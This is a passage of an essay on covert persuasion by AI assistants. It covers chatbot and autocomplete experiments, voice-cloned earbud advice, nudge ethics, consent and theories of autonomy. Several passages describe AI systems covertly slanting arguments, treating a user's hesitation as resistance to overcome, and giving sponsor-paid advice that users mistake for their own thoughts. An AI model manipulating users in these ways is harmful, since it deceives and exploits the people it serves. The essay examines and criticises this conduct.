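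The effect probably depends most on whether people are asked to discuss the subject. In the third week of their study, before the covert arguments about basic income began, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They had instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants and to give others both sides. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the covert arguments. The researchers describe the instructions as similar to the covert ones, so most of the difference may have come from making people talk about the subject.

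That shift had fallen to 0.101 three weeks later, which suggests that delay also reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Among people who had a natural opening for basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert chatbot's effect was 0.099 standard deviations, nearly three times the overall figure. These people weren't a random group, so they may have differed in other ways. Nobody has yet shown how long the shift from autocomplete lasts, since both 2026 experiments measured only short-term effects.

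The measures also differ. A person can move a few points along a line, or half a point on a scale, without changing how they would vote. In the hypothetical vote on the $1,500 payment, Velez and colleagues counted only people who crossed from support to neutrality or opposition, or the other way. The choice blindness results look dramatic partly because the tablet moved answers across the middle of the line, so people who half-believed the false answer could easily end up on the other side of the issue.

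It is less clear how much depends on who does the writing. Participants wrote the essays in the autocomplete experiments and gave the reasons in half of the choice blindness trials, while the covert chatbot made its own arguments. Putting an opinion into words probably helps make it last. But the chatbot also made its own arguments in the open conversation and was highly persuasive, so people can be persuaded by an argument they didn't write.

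People in the open conversation also rated the chatbot 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than a chatbot discussing an unrelated topic, but it still changed many of their minds. Together with the failed warnings, this suggests that noticing an attempt to persuade offers limited protection against it.

Naaman worries that a biased model could decide an election, telling Science News that "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Velez and colleagues agree that small effects could matter in a close race, but they also cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. A chatbot has to wait for the user to raise the subject or risk seeming odd. An assistant that speaks first, like Mirai, would have many more opportunities, such as commenting on a campaign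 poster as the wearer walked past. Frequent comments would also make the assistant easier to notice, and the wearer might switch it off.

### Persuasion in the listener's own voice

No published experiment appears to have tested whether an AI changes people's opinions more when it speaks in their own voice. The closest evidence is about exercise. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave ten people a new motivational message each day for a week, spoken in a clone of their own voice and based on a questionnaire about their current situation. Another nine people watched videos showing their own face on a fitter person's body, and nine had neither. The videos improved performance at first, but the voice messages had no significant effect.

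The voice group had only ten people, so the experiment could have missed a real benefit. It also didn't test the same messages in a stranger's voice. Persuading someone to do another minute of exercise they already want to do is different from changing their opinion of the death penalty.

There are some reasons to think a person's own voice could be more persuasive. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which clones of people's own voices produced stronger emotional responses and a greater sense of closeness than other human or AI voices. Lind and colleagues argue that people don't always fully know what they mean before they speak, and work it out partly by listening to themselves. If so, hearing their own voice express an opinion might affect what they think their opinion is, at least when they are the ones talking.

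Researchers could test this with existing software. *DAVID*, which describes a program that changes the emotional tone of a person's voice as they speak, proposes having people read texts aloud while the program makes them sound happier or sadder. It predicts that they will feel more negative about a text they heard themselves read sadly. In an earlier study it cites, people didn't notice when software altered the emotion in their voice. But those people were speaking, and someone wearing an assistant may be silent when they hear a clone of their own voice. If the clone suddenly praised a politician, it might be more persuasive than a stranger's voice, or it might just be unsettling.

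## Nudging, disclosure and consent to influence one does not notice

Warnings didn't stop slanted autocomplete from shifting people's opinions, so telling users about an influence may not protect them from it. Their consent might still make the influence acceptable. Fang and colleagues call Mirai's prompts nudges. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for almost two decades about whether it can be fair to nudge people without their noticing.

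### The case for nudges

One of Thaler and Sunstein's standard examples is a school cafeteria. Students tend to take the food they come to first, so a manager can get them to eat better by putting the fruit before the cake. Another is Save More Tomorrow, a scheme that asks employees to commit next year's pay rise to their pension, because people find it easier to give up money they don't have yet. Both use a known quirk of decision-making to steer people towards something probably good for them, while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

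A school cafeteria has to put food in some order, and any order will influence what students eat. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, Sunstein makes the same point about websites, which must have some design, and tells critics, "You cannot wish nudging away." This argument doesn't do much to justify nudges from an assistant in an earbud, because the assistant can stay silent. Sunstein defends optional nudges by arguing that they often make people's lives easier and better, and can promote autonomy by teaching people something or sparing them a subject that bores them.

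In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) objects that the psychological mechanisms behind nudges "typically work better in the dark". Students who learn why a cafeteria puts fruit first in line may reach past it. Bovens thinks students who take the first food they see are not fully in control, because its position is no reason to prefer it. People who notice such a pattern in themselves tend to correct it. For example, car buyers will add an expensive radio when they buy a car but would never pay that much for it a day later, and they try to be more consistent when someone points this out.

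Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, quoted by Collins in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, argue that deliberately shaping a choice through a nudge "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if the person would have chosen just as badly without it. On this view, an insurance customer who would otherwise have picked a plan because of its logo can still object to being steered. Hansen and Jespersen (2013), in *Nudge and the manipulation of choice*, similarly argue that policymakers who intervene on purpose take on responsibilities, even though people's surroundings always influence them.

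### Announcing a policy and showing each nudge

Suppose a government fights obesity by inserting pictures of happy people eating carrots into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. Thaler and Sunstein would object even if the government announced the policy, because nobody could monitor what it was doing.

Bovens distinguishes two kinds of openness. A government has *type interference transparency* if it says what kinds of methods it uses, and *token interference transparency* if people can recognise each use as it happens. For the second kind, it is enough that a watchful person could spot each nudge, work out its purpose and complain if the government went too far, even if no sign announces the nudge. The carrot pictures fail this test because detecting them takes experts with special equipment, and Bovens thinks ordinary people should be able to check for themselves.

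*Notes on the limits of nudge ethics manipulation* more specifically defines a nudge as non-transparent if people can't reconstruct who is behind it, what the intention is or how it works.

An earbud that plays "I should take the cheaper one" makes a sound, so a watchful wearer could notice it. If the wearer mistook the sentence for their own thought, the influence would be as hidden as the placement of carrots in a cafeteria. Even a wearer who recognised the voice might have no way to discover that an insurer was paying for the advice. Hundreds of students walk past the same fruit in a cafeteria, and any of them can complain about how it is arranged, but nobody else can object to the earbud's advice because only the wearer hears it.

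### How well nudges work

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 effects from 212 publications and estimated that nudges change behaviour by 0.43 standard deviations on average. That would move a typical person past about two-thirds of the people who weren't nudged. But researchers and journals tend to publish successes, which inflates such averages. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data using a method that averages several models of how unsuccessful results go missing:

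| Type of nudge | Before correction (standard deviations) | After correction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.14) |
| Providing or reframing information | 0.25 | 0.00 (0.00 to 0.00) |
| Changing how options are arranged, for example with defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| Helping people follow through, for example with reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 (0.00 to 0.07) |

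Maier and colleagues' data fit an overall average effect of zero and a real average effect about equally well, so "no evidence" doesn't mean they showed the average to be zero. The data do count against an average effect for reminders and similar help, by about nine to one, and Mirai's prompts seem to belong in that group. But effects varied within each group, so some nudges probably work even where the average is close to zero.

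*No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputes the original estimate and gives a corrected average of 0.01. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging? 43* (2026) criticises both reanalyses for assuming that the true effects follow a bell curve. If the curve is centred near zero, almost half of all nudges must backfire. Only 9% of the published effects are negative, so under this assumption many negative results must have gone unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked well and hardly any backfired.

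Replication Index calculates that even in Maier and colleagues' model, the nudges that work in the intended direction have an average effect of 0.26. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks nudges never work, but it is less useful to a designer, who doesn't know beforehand whether a new nudge will work. The original average also mixes very different things. One of its largest effects, more than three standard deviations, came from a cafeteria that served bigger portions. Measured by the calories people ate in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.8.

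DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, avoided much of this dispute by including every trial run by two of the largest American nudge units, which test nudges for governments, for a total of 126 trials and 23 million people. Nudges in academic journals raised the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged by 8.7 percentage points, but those in the nudge units' trials raised it by only 1.4. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The best estimate is therefore that nudges have a small effect on average, though a few, probably including some defaults, have a much larger one.

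### Telling people about the nudge

Researchers have tested whether nudges still work when people are told about them, mostly using defaults, which are options that apply unless people change them. Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015), in *Warning*, asked people to complete a hypothetical advance directive, a document stating what medical treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. The researchers disclosed the defaults either before people completed the directive or afterwards, when they could revise their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices.

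*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Nudges worked slightly better when a message disclosed them, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage isn't reliable, because two corrections for publication bias reduced it to about zero and a third raised it to 0.40. It also disappeared when the researchers looked only at studies that included people who weren't nudged. But on average, disclosure doesn't seem to make nudges weaker.

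Disclosure does sometimes weaken a nudge. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, describes an experiment in which disclosing a default reduced the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%.

Disclosed defaults may keep working partly because people treat them as advice. *Nudgeability* (De Ridder et al., 2022) describes experiments in which preselecting university courses had more effect when students learned that the university administration had done it. If people do read defaults this way, a default may be less of a trick than Bovens supposed.

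These experiments do not show that nudges work just as well on people who are aware of them. Michaelsen points out that in several studies, about half the participants or fewer could correctly answer a simple multiple-choice question about the disclosure. In one pair of studies, about a third of people noticed a preselected option without a disclosure message, and almost 60% noticed it with one. In another, 71% of students noticed a default that nobody had mentioned. So some people in the "transparent" groups were unaware of the nudge, and many in the "covert" groups were aware of it.

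Some of the messages also encouraged people to comply. One said that by doing so, "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives". Many participants came from online panels where their pay could depend on the researchers' approval, so they had a reason to be helpful.

About 88% of the effects in Bruns and colleagues' analysis involved defaults, and only two of the 23 publications reported field experiments. A default stays on the screen while people think about it, and they can usually undo it with a click, whereas a sentence spoken in their ear is over in two seconds and leaves no option to deselect.

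### What an AI assistant adds

A cafeteria manager arranges the food once for everybody, without knowing who has diabetes or who skipped breakfast, whereas an assistant can choose its words and timing to suit one person. The legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term "hypernudges" for nudges that software continually personalises and updates using people's data.

Louis Rosenberg, a researcher in augmented reality and AI, argues in a VentureBeat article that wearable assistants will differ from earlier technology in a basic way. In his view, a tool such as a bicycle amplifies what a person puts into it, but a wearable assistant forms a feedback loop around the person. It observes them, says something, observes their reaction and adjusts.

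Suppose the earbud recommends the cheaper insurance plan, and the wearer moves the cursor back to the hospital costs. The assistant then says "I'm hardly ever ill", and the wearer buys the plan. An assistant built to help the wearer decide well would treat that movement as a sign of a concern to address, while one built to sell the plan would treat it as resistance to overcome and might record which sentence worked. Rosenberg worries that people who get useful advice from an assistant all day won't be able to tell when its aim changes from helping them to influencing them.

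Such an assistant could pass Bovens's test and still mislead the wearer. They might notice every sentence and find each one reasonable, but miss the pattern of the assistant repeating some arguments and dropping others. A clone of their own voice could make the pattern even harder to notice, because it gives them less reason to be watchful.

Rosenberg's argument is a prediction, and the evidence so far is mixed. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested had little effect, though its instructions were restrained. Better data and timing might also make an assistant's reminders more effective than ordinary ones, as Mirai's designers hope.

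Rosenberg (2026) would prohibit assistants from using feedback loops to talk people into anything they haven't explicitly asked for help with. Even when users ask, Rosenberg would allow this only for medical, health and educational purposes, and users would have to opt in case by case. Assistants would also have to tell users when they were speaking for a sponsor, if the law allowed conversational advertising at all. These restrictions would probably permit Mirai's advice about soda but not its attempts to keep a programmer off YouTube. That seems too strict for a user who asked for both and whose assistant has no sponsor.

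### Choosing the goal and choosing the prompt

Mirai's prompts may still be nudges even though its users set their own goals. Bovens discusses a dieter who freely decides to rearrange the fridge so that the carrots are in front, and later takes them because they are in front. Bovens counts this as a nudge that a person applies to themselves, and sees little to object to in it, or in choosing a partner partly because they nudge.

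By this reasoning, Mirai's prompts can be nudges and still be acceptable. But the dieter decides where to put the carrots, while Mirai's user chooses only the goal and leaves the timing and wording of each prompt to the software. Someone who asked for help to eat better didn't necessarily ask to hear "My body deserves better than this" when reaching for a soda.

In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) tested what makes people feel that such help is their own. Pattie Maes, who worked on Mirai, was a co-author. They asked 300 people to name a goal involving walking, screen time or healthy eating. For 240 of them, an AI then built an app with features they had picked, such as reminders. All 240 had also answered three questions about their interests and motivation, but the software passed the answers to the AI for only half of them. Half of the 240 could request up to three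 revisions. The other 60 people received a standard tracking app.

Among people who couldn't request revisions, those whose answers had reached the AI rated their ownership of the app at 3.49 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for those whose answers hadn't. The first group also felt they had more choice, although both groups had made the same choices and differed only in what information about them the software had passed to the AI. Being able to revise the app, which gave people real control over it, had no detectable effect on either feeling.

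These comparisons were exploratory, and the difference in perceived choice was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Each revision rebuilt the whole app, sometimes losing parts that people liked, so a better editing tool might have increased their sense of ownership. The study lasted one session and didn't measure whether anyone walked more or ate better. None of the AI-built apps beat the standard one on what people said they intended to do.

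If the pattern holds, Mirai's users might feel that its prompts are theirs because Mirai has detailed information about them, even if they had little say in the prompts' content. Their sense of choice would then be poor evidence that they had agreed to a particular prompt. Ahmed and colleagues' apps had to state that AI was involved, but Mirai does not have to.

### Consent in the insurance case

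Suppose the insurance wearer's set-up screen, which they agreed to three weeks earlier, said the assistant would give first-person advice in a copy of their voice.

This disclosure describes the method. Michaelsen proposes that, to deliberate freely, people need to know both that a nudge is present and what it is steering them towards. The set-up screen couldn't tell the wearer that the assistant would recommend the cheaper plan, because nobody knew then that the wearer would be choosing between these two plans. The wearer could only learn what the assistant would recommend at about the time they heard the advice. The original screen would also be out of date if an insurer later began paying for recommendations.

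*Understanding* is harder. Many people in the default experiments misunderstood a message they had only just read, and the wearer read theirs three weeks ago. Nobody has measured how often wearers mistake the voice for their own thoughts or how much the voice adds to the advice's persuasive power, so no screen could give them those figures. But people can consent to unknown risks, as volunteers in early drug trials do, if somebody tells them the risks are unknown.

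The wearer's consent looks voluntary because they bought the earbud freely. It would look less voluntary if their employer had required it. Rosenberg predicts in VentureBeat that people without these assistants will feel disadvantaged when others wear them, which would put pressure on them to wear one too. Defaults can also influence consent. The Stream Ring's cloned voice is reportedly the default, and this default is itself a nudge that may help secure the wearer's agreement to later nudges. It is hardly coercion, but it makes the testers' decision to keep the voice weaker evidence that they preferred it.

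Withdrawing consent by taking out the earbud stops future advice, but it doesn't undo the purchase or restore the wearer's memory of whose idea the cheaper plan was.

### Agreeing in advance

Still, someone could reply that they agreed to this. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore his later pleas. A Mirai user who has ignored every reminder on their phone might know themselves equally well, and want one that reaches them before they can argue with it. Bovens notes that even the nudges people set for themselves work best when people can forget about them. If the assistant had to disclose every prompt, this user might lose the help they asked for, and it would be strange to take that help away in the name of autonomy.

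Researchers already accept some arrangements of this kind. People may agree to join a psychology experiment knowing that the researchers will mislead them about some details. In medicine, Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues reported in 2010 that people with irritable bowel syndrome who knowingly took placebos felt more relief than people who took no pills. So people can welcome an influence that doesn't work by giving them reasons, and it may work even when they know about it.

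A patient who takes an open-label placebo has been told what it is and sees every pill, which supports giving advice in a voice the wearer can recognise as the assistant's. Deception in a psychology experiment normally needs an ethics committee's approval, lasts for a limited time and ends with the researchers explaining what they did. An assistant might run for years without any of these safeguards. Consent given in advance may not replace them. Odysseus agreed to be tied to the mast, but he knew what the danger was and when it would be over, and his crew had nothing to gain by steering him onto the rocks. A wearer who agrees in advance to influence they won't notice may have none of these assurances.

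Advance consent is most convincing when the goal is narrow, the period is short and nobody else profits. Someone who asks the assistant Mirai to keep them off soda for a month, and can read its prompts afterwards, nearly meets these conditions. Agreeing to "advice" is much less convincing as consent to a later recommendation about health insurance, especially if the insurer paid for it.

A further objection is that people can't withdraw from an influence they don't notice. Odysseus chose to give up the option of withdrawing when he had himself tied to the mast, but the insurance wearer was told they could stop at any time. To use that right, they need some idea of how the assistant is affecting their decisions, and an unnoticed influence gives them no reason to reconsider.

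The objection also applies to wearers who recognise the voice as the assistant's, as most probably do with current devices. They may not notice if its advice always favours one company. They may also later remember the advice as their own idea, and so leave it out when judging whether the assistant has been good for them.

A developer could try to solve this by announcing the assistant's aim before every piece of advice. That would disclose the influence and perhaps help users understand it. But warnings didn't weaken the effect of the slanted autocomplete, and defaults tend to keep working even when they are disclosed.

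People may go along with an influence they know about because they don't mind it or because they can't resist it. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026) reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge was disclosed. This fits the first explanation, which is plausible for a default involving a few cents. That explanation is less plausible for opinions on the death penalty, which few people would want a biased program to change, although those who found its arguments reasonable might not have minded. Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by paying people to give the opinion they would have held without the AI. If their answers still shifted, they probably couldn't resist the influence.

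De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people can resist a nudge even when it isn't transparent. A wearer who is terrified of hospital bills might reject the cheaper plan whether they thought the suggestion came from the assistant or from themselves. Developers would therefore have to test separately whether users know about an influence and whether they can resist it.

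Disclosure could make a person's consent to an assistant's influence informed without giving them any control over that influence. Similarly, an adult who knows the effects of wine can consent to drinking it, but that knowledge won't keep them sober. If an insurance salesperson kept filling their glass and then got them to sign a contract, many people would hesitate to hold the drinker to it. A user's agreement to use the assistant might likewise be valid without covering a plan they bought on its advice.

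## Arguments over whether such assistants undermine autonomy

Even if the insurance wearer validly agreed to use the assistant, the decision it prompted may not have been their own.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) reports that philosophers agree on the clearest threats to autonomy, such as brainwashing and addiction, but not on what makes them threats. Everyone's decisions depend on influences they didn't choose, so a theory of autonomy has to explain why only some of these influences undermine it. Some philosophers look at what people think of their own motives, and others at how those motives developed or whether someone else was secretly directing the person's decisions.

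To compare these approaches, suppose the wearer mistakes "I should take the cheaper one" for their own thought and buys the cheaper insurance plan. A month later, they read a log showing that the assistant produced the sentence and that the insurer paid for it. The wearer is unconcerned and says they would still choose the cheaper plan.

### Endorsing one's motives

Harry Frankfurt set out the best-known endorsement account in a 1971 paper. Pomona College teaching notes explain its terms. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. People also have desires about their desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for a drug, to understand what patients go through, without wanting to take it. The doctor would have a *second-order volition* only if they wanted the craving to move them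 to act.

Frankfurt compares an unwilling addict with a willing one who craves the same drug. The unwilling addict wants the craving not to move him, so when he gives in, he can say that a force other than his own made him do it. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction. He lacks freedom of the will because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about it, but Frankfurt says he takes it "freely and of his own free will".

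The insurance wearer resembles the willing addict, except that the wearer is not compelled. The assistant's sentence created or strengthened a wish to save money each month, and the wearer is content that this wish decided the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on a strict account of this kind, it doesn't matter where people's attitudes towards their motives come from, or whether they are rational or well informed. On that view, the insurer's payment, even if dishonest, did not make the choice any less the wearer's own.

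This approach takes users at their word. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* criticises institutions that treat users' accounts of their experience with AI as symptoms of confusion, and argues that anyone who overrides such an account must first justify doing so. The paper is about people who see humanlike qualities in chatbots, not people who mistake a chatbot's words for their own thoughts, but a critic who dismisses the wearer's contentment owes them a similar justification. The wearer's account of where the sentence came from has less authority, because a log can prove it wrong.

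The main difficulty is that an assistant could shape the endorsement too. Over several months, it might repeat "I'm careful with money" and "I don't waste time worrying about my health" in the wearer's voice, until the wearer approved of being someone who buys the cheaper plan. *Threat from Manipulation Arguments* (2018) discusses Beth, a manipulated person whose desires are aligned as Frankfurt requires. We can suppose that she also responds to reasons and acts consistently with her new character. The example concerns moral responsibility, but it raises the same problem for autonomy, because Beth endorses her motives only because she was manipulated. No assistant is known to have changed anyone this much. The covert chatbot that Velez and colleagues tested barely shifted opinions on one policy in eight weeks.

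Frankfurt's own paper suggests that agreement between a person's desires may not be enough for free will. He writes that a person can feel a lack of free will on realising that this agreement is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The wearer might feel something similar on reading the log, even if they like the plan and like being thrifty.

Gerald Dworkin, whose account resembles Frankfurt's, explicitly considers where an endorsement comes from. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he holds that people are autonomous only when they identify with the influences that motivate them and the process of identification meets certain conditions. A later version, quoted in Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999), rules out influences that make the process "in some way alien to the individual". Dworkin could therefore object to months of remarks about thrift even if the wearer came to agree with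 them. It is harder to say what makes an influence alien, since a thrifty friend might have had the same effect.

### How the motive came about

John Christman developed his account of autonomy from Frankfurt's and Dworkin's. In *Autonomous by default*, Quante (2012) regards its historical component as a crucial advance. Mele (2020), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the first condition Christman set in 1991 for being autonomous with respect to a desire: the person didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention.

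For Christman, the wearer must be happy to have acted on a wish to save money and must also be someone who wouldn't have resisted the way they came to have that wish. A wearer who says, "I bought this thing to push me into decisions, and I don't care who pays for it," meets both requirements. Another wearer might like the plan just as much but say that they would have taken out the earbud if they had known about the insurer. That wearer endorses the motive but fails the second requirement.

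The condition suits cases of source confusion because it covers processes that people didn't notice at the time, but it is difficult to apply. Wearers may be too forgiving about how they came to choose the plan if they are pleased with it, or too harsh if they have just received a hospital bill. Christman, in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, also considers the problem that an account based on self-reflection seems to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. After only a week, Zindulka and colleagues' participants had trouble remembering whether an idea was theirs or a chatbot's, so without a log, a wearer might not know there was anything to resist.

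Christman and the philosopher Alfred Mele also emphasise people's ability to evaluate their motives in light of their other beliefs and desires, and to change those motives. Someone whose upbringing had destroyed this ability would in effect be controlled by whoever raised them. A two-second sentence about insurance does not destroy it, since the wearer could still remember an old heart problem and choose the other plan. It would be more worrying if the assistant talked the wearer out of such doubts whenever they arose.

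*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* explains that some philosophers distinguish manipulation from ordinary influence by whether it bypasses a person's capacities for control over their mental life. Implanting a desire in a sleeping person's brain would clearly bypass those capacities. The insurance sentence seems to bypass them only partly. The wearer can weigh the price it mentions against other considerations, but won't question the adviser's motives if they mistake the sentence for their own thought. How much this matters depends on what the wearer would have learned by questioning those motives.

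### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to understand their decision. People usually know when they are being persuaded or coerced, because persuasion openly offers them reasons and coercion openly removes their acceptable options.

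The vulnerabilities can be biases that most people share or weaknesses specific to one person. For example, Susser and colleagues would condemn a psychiatrist who advertised to people suspected of having depression at the hours when they were thought to feel worst. An insurer that secretly paid for advice to be given in a voice the wearer wouldn't question would probably be manipulating the wearer too.

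Whether the assistant's maker was also manipulating the wearer depends partly on why it cloned their voice. A maker who wanted to stop wearers from questioning the advice would fit the definition of manipulation, but one who only wanted them to remember it better might not. If a wearer accidentally mistook a neutral assistant's sentence for their own thought, nobody would have manipulated them, although they would be just as wrong about where the sentence came from.

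Susser and colleagues argue that digital technology is well suited to manipulation partly because people stop noticing devices they use often. Smartphone users pay attention to the message rather than the screen, and an experienced earbud wearer might likewise think about the insurance plans and forget the earbud. But people can stop noticing a device without source confusion, which would involve mistaking its suggestions for their own thoughts.

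On this account, a wearer who doesn't mind being influenced may still have been harmed, because manipulation harms the process of deciding and not only the outcome. Susser and colleagues say that manipulating someone into eating better and exercising still makes him "opaque to himself". They compare this to a lifelong bad habit that vanishes overnight, leaving the person happy to be rid of it but confused and suspicious about why it vanished. They accept that a large enough benefit can justify the harm, for instance when manipulation is the only way to save someone's life.

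Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, reply that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that reminds users of their goals, points out where social expectations may have influenced them, and encourages them to reconsider. Cordula, a devoted user, stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon. She endorses her new life on reflection and responds well to reasons, but Klenk and Hancock think she still seems manipulated because the app's influence over her is overpowering.

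The example doesn't work well against Susser and colleagues, who count influence as manipulation only if it is covert. Cordula knows what the app is for and can see what it tells her, so on their definition it may not be manipulating her. Klenk and Hancock's other argument is harder to answer. Whenever someone endorses a choice, we can ask how they came to endorse it, then whether they endorse the grounds for that, and so on without end. Manipulation could enter at any stage, and if autonomy required freedom from it at every stage, hardly anyone would be autonomous. Klenk and Hancock conclude that researchers need to test whether technology reduces autonomy instead of inferring it from the word "manipulation".

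The table applies the definitions to three versions of the insurance case in which the wearer mistook the sentence for a thought but still likes the plan:

| What the wearer learns, and their reaction | Frankfurt | Christman | Susser and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody paid for the advice or tried to disguise it, and the wearer doesn't mind how they came to choose | The choice is their own | The choice is their own | Nobody manipulated them |
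| The insurer secretly paid, and the wearer doesn't mind | The choice is their own | The choice is their own | The insurer manipulated them, which is a harm even if they are content |
| The insurer secretly paid, and the wearer would have resisted if they had known | The choice is their own | The choice is not their own | The insurer manipulated them |

### The assistant as part of the mind

A defender of these assistants could reject the assumption behind all three verdicts, that the sentence came from outside the wearer's mind. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argue that a person's thinking can include objects outside the head. They use the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Imagining a shape turned by 90 degrees takes about a second, while turning it on the screen with a button takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press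 the button to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened in the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* calls this the parity principle.

Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. They argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she searched her memory. They identify four features of the notebook that make this plausible:

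- Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- He can get at the information without difficulty.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

A strong case can be made that an assistant could be part of its wearer's thinking. Suppose the wearer has relied on the earbud for years, and it compares the two plans using their savings, medical history and attitude to risk. If their brain had made the same comparison unconsciously and produced the sentence "I should take the cheaper one", we would call the sentence their own thought. By the parity principle, we should treat the assistant's comparison the same way. A wearer who took the sentence as a product of their own thinking would then be right, even though it reached them through an earbud.

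Clark and Chalmers allow other people to form part of someone's mind, so an assistant isn't ruled out just because, unlike a notebook, it may have aims of its own. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, whose wife remembered people's names for him in crowded hotel lobbies. A secretary or accountant might play a similar role, which depends on a high degree of trust, reliance and accessibility. They also quote a novel whose narrator gets information from a computer system without noticing any boundary, and asks "how do I know what is system and what is Zhang?" On their view, the system's contribution could be part of Zhang's thinking even if Zhang couldn't tell that it came from the system.

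The wearer had never endorsed the insurance sentence before hearing it, so it lacks the notebook's fourth feature. Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether a belief needs this feature, and the Tetris argument doesn't depend on it. But the feature does distinguish storing a person's conclusions from generating new ones. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose the term "midtended" for thinking that combines human and AI contributions in this way. They place it between processes that extend outside the person and creation that the person intends and directs from within.

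Automatic endorsement is a bigger problem. Otto can reasonably trust his notebook because he wrote it himself, but an insurer that pays the assistant's maker can influence what the assistant tells its wearer. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that somebody had inserted by tampering, and leave the question open. They do argue that a twin of Otto who had mistakenly written down 51st Street would believe the museum was there. A software update might similarly change a wearer's beliefs overnight, if the assistant met the conditions for being part of their mind. Unlike overnight changes in the brain, the update could include a sponsor's preferences that a company had chosen to install.

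An assistant's unprompted remarks are a greater concern when a company times them for its own benefit. The fact that the assistant speaks without being asked matters less, because people's own memories also come to them unasked, as when someone suddenly remembers an appointment.

Even if the assistant is part of the wearer's mind, it could undermine their autonomy. The unwilling addict's craving is inside his head, but he still fails to govern himself when he gives in to it. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, an insurer that biased the assistant's advice would be tampering with the wearer's mind. People who defend these products as extensions of the mind therefore have a reason to support stricter limits on the companies that provide them.

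The defence is much stronger if users control the system. An assistant is far more like Otto's notebook if the wearer runs it on their own computer, sets its instructions, approves each update and accepts no sponsored advice, although they still can't inspect everything the model learned in training. The wearer also needs to keep noticing that the assistant is there. Otto knows when he is consulting his notebook, so he can replace it if it gets wet or stop trusting it if he finds someone else's handwriting. How retrieval feels therefore affects whether people can maintain a source and judge whether to trust it, even if Clark and Chalmers are right that it doesn't determine whether something is a belief.

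### Thoughts from forgotten sources

Ordinary thoughts also arrive without warning, often from forgotten sources. A person who thinks "I should take the cheaper one" may be repeating an aunt's advice, a newspaper column or an old advertisement. If this doesn't undermine the person's autonomy, it is unclear why a sentence from an earbud would. Some philosophers accept that the two cases are alike but conclude that neither choice is autonomous. They argue that people don't govern themselves if their motives result entirely from causes beyond their control, and that mind control only makes this easier to see.

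Susser and colleagues reply that people can usually reflect on ordinary influences, understand them and take them into account. That seems too optimistic when the influence is an aunt's advice that the wearer no longer remembers. They add that people need only be able to reflect on their motives in principle, but a wearer who could look up the assistant's log would also meet that condition. The main difference between the aunt and the insurer is that the aunt wasn't trying to exploit a weakness to sell this plan.

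Such assistants also differ from ordinary social influences in scale. A person may absorb thrift from an aunt and caution from a neighbour, but an assistant used by millions could push them all in the same direction while each believed they had reached the conclusion alone. Agreement with friends would then seem like independent confirmation. Newspapers and television have also reached millions, but their audiences usually know which newspaper or channel they are relying on.

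The number of people using these assistants is a better reason to worry about society than about any one wearer's autonomy. The same sentence would affect a wearer in the same way if nobody else heard it, so scale does not make their choice less their own. But Susser and colleagues point out that democratic institutions are supposed to record decisions that people have made with meaningful independence. Elections would do this less well if one company supplied many voters' reasons.

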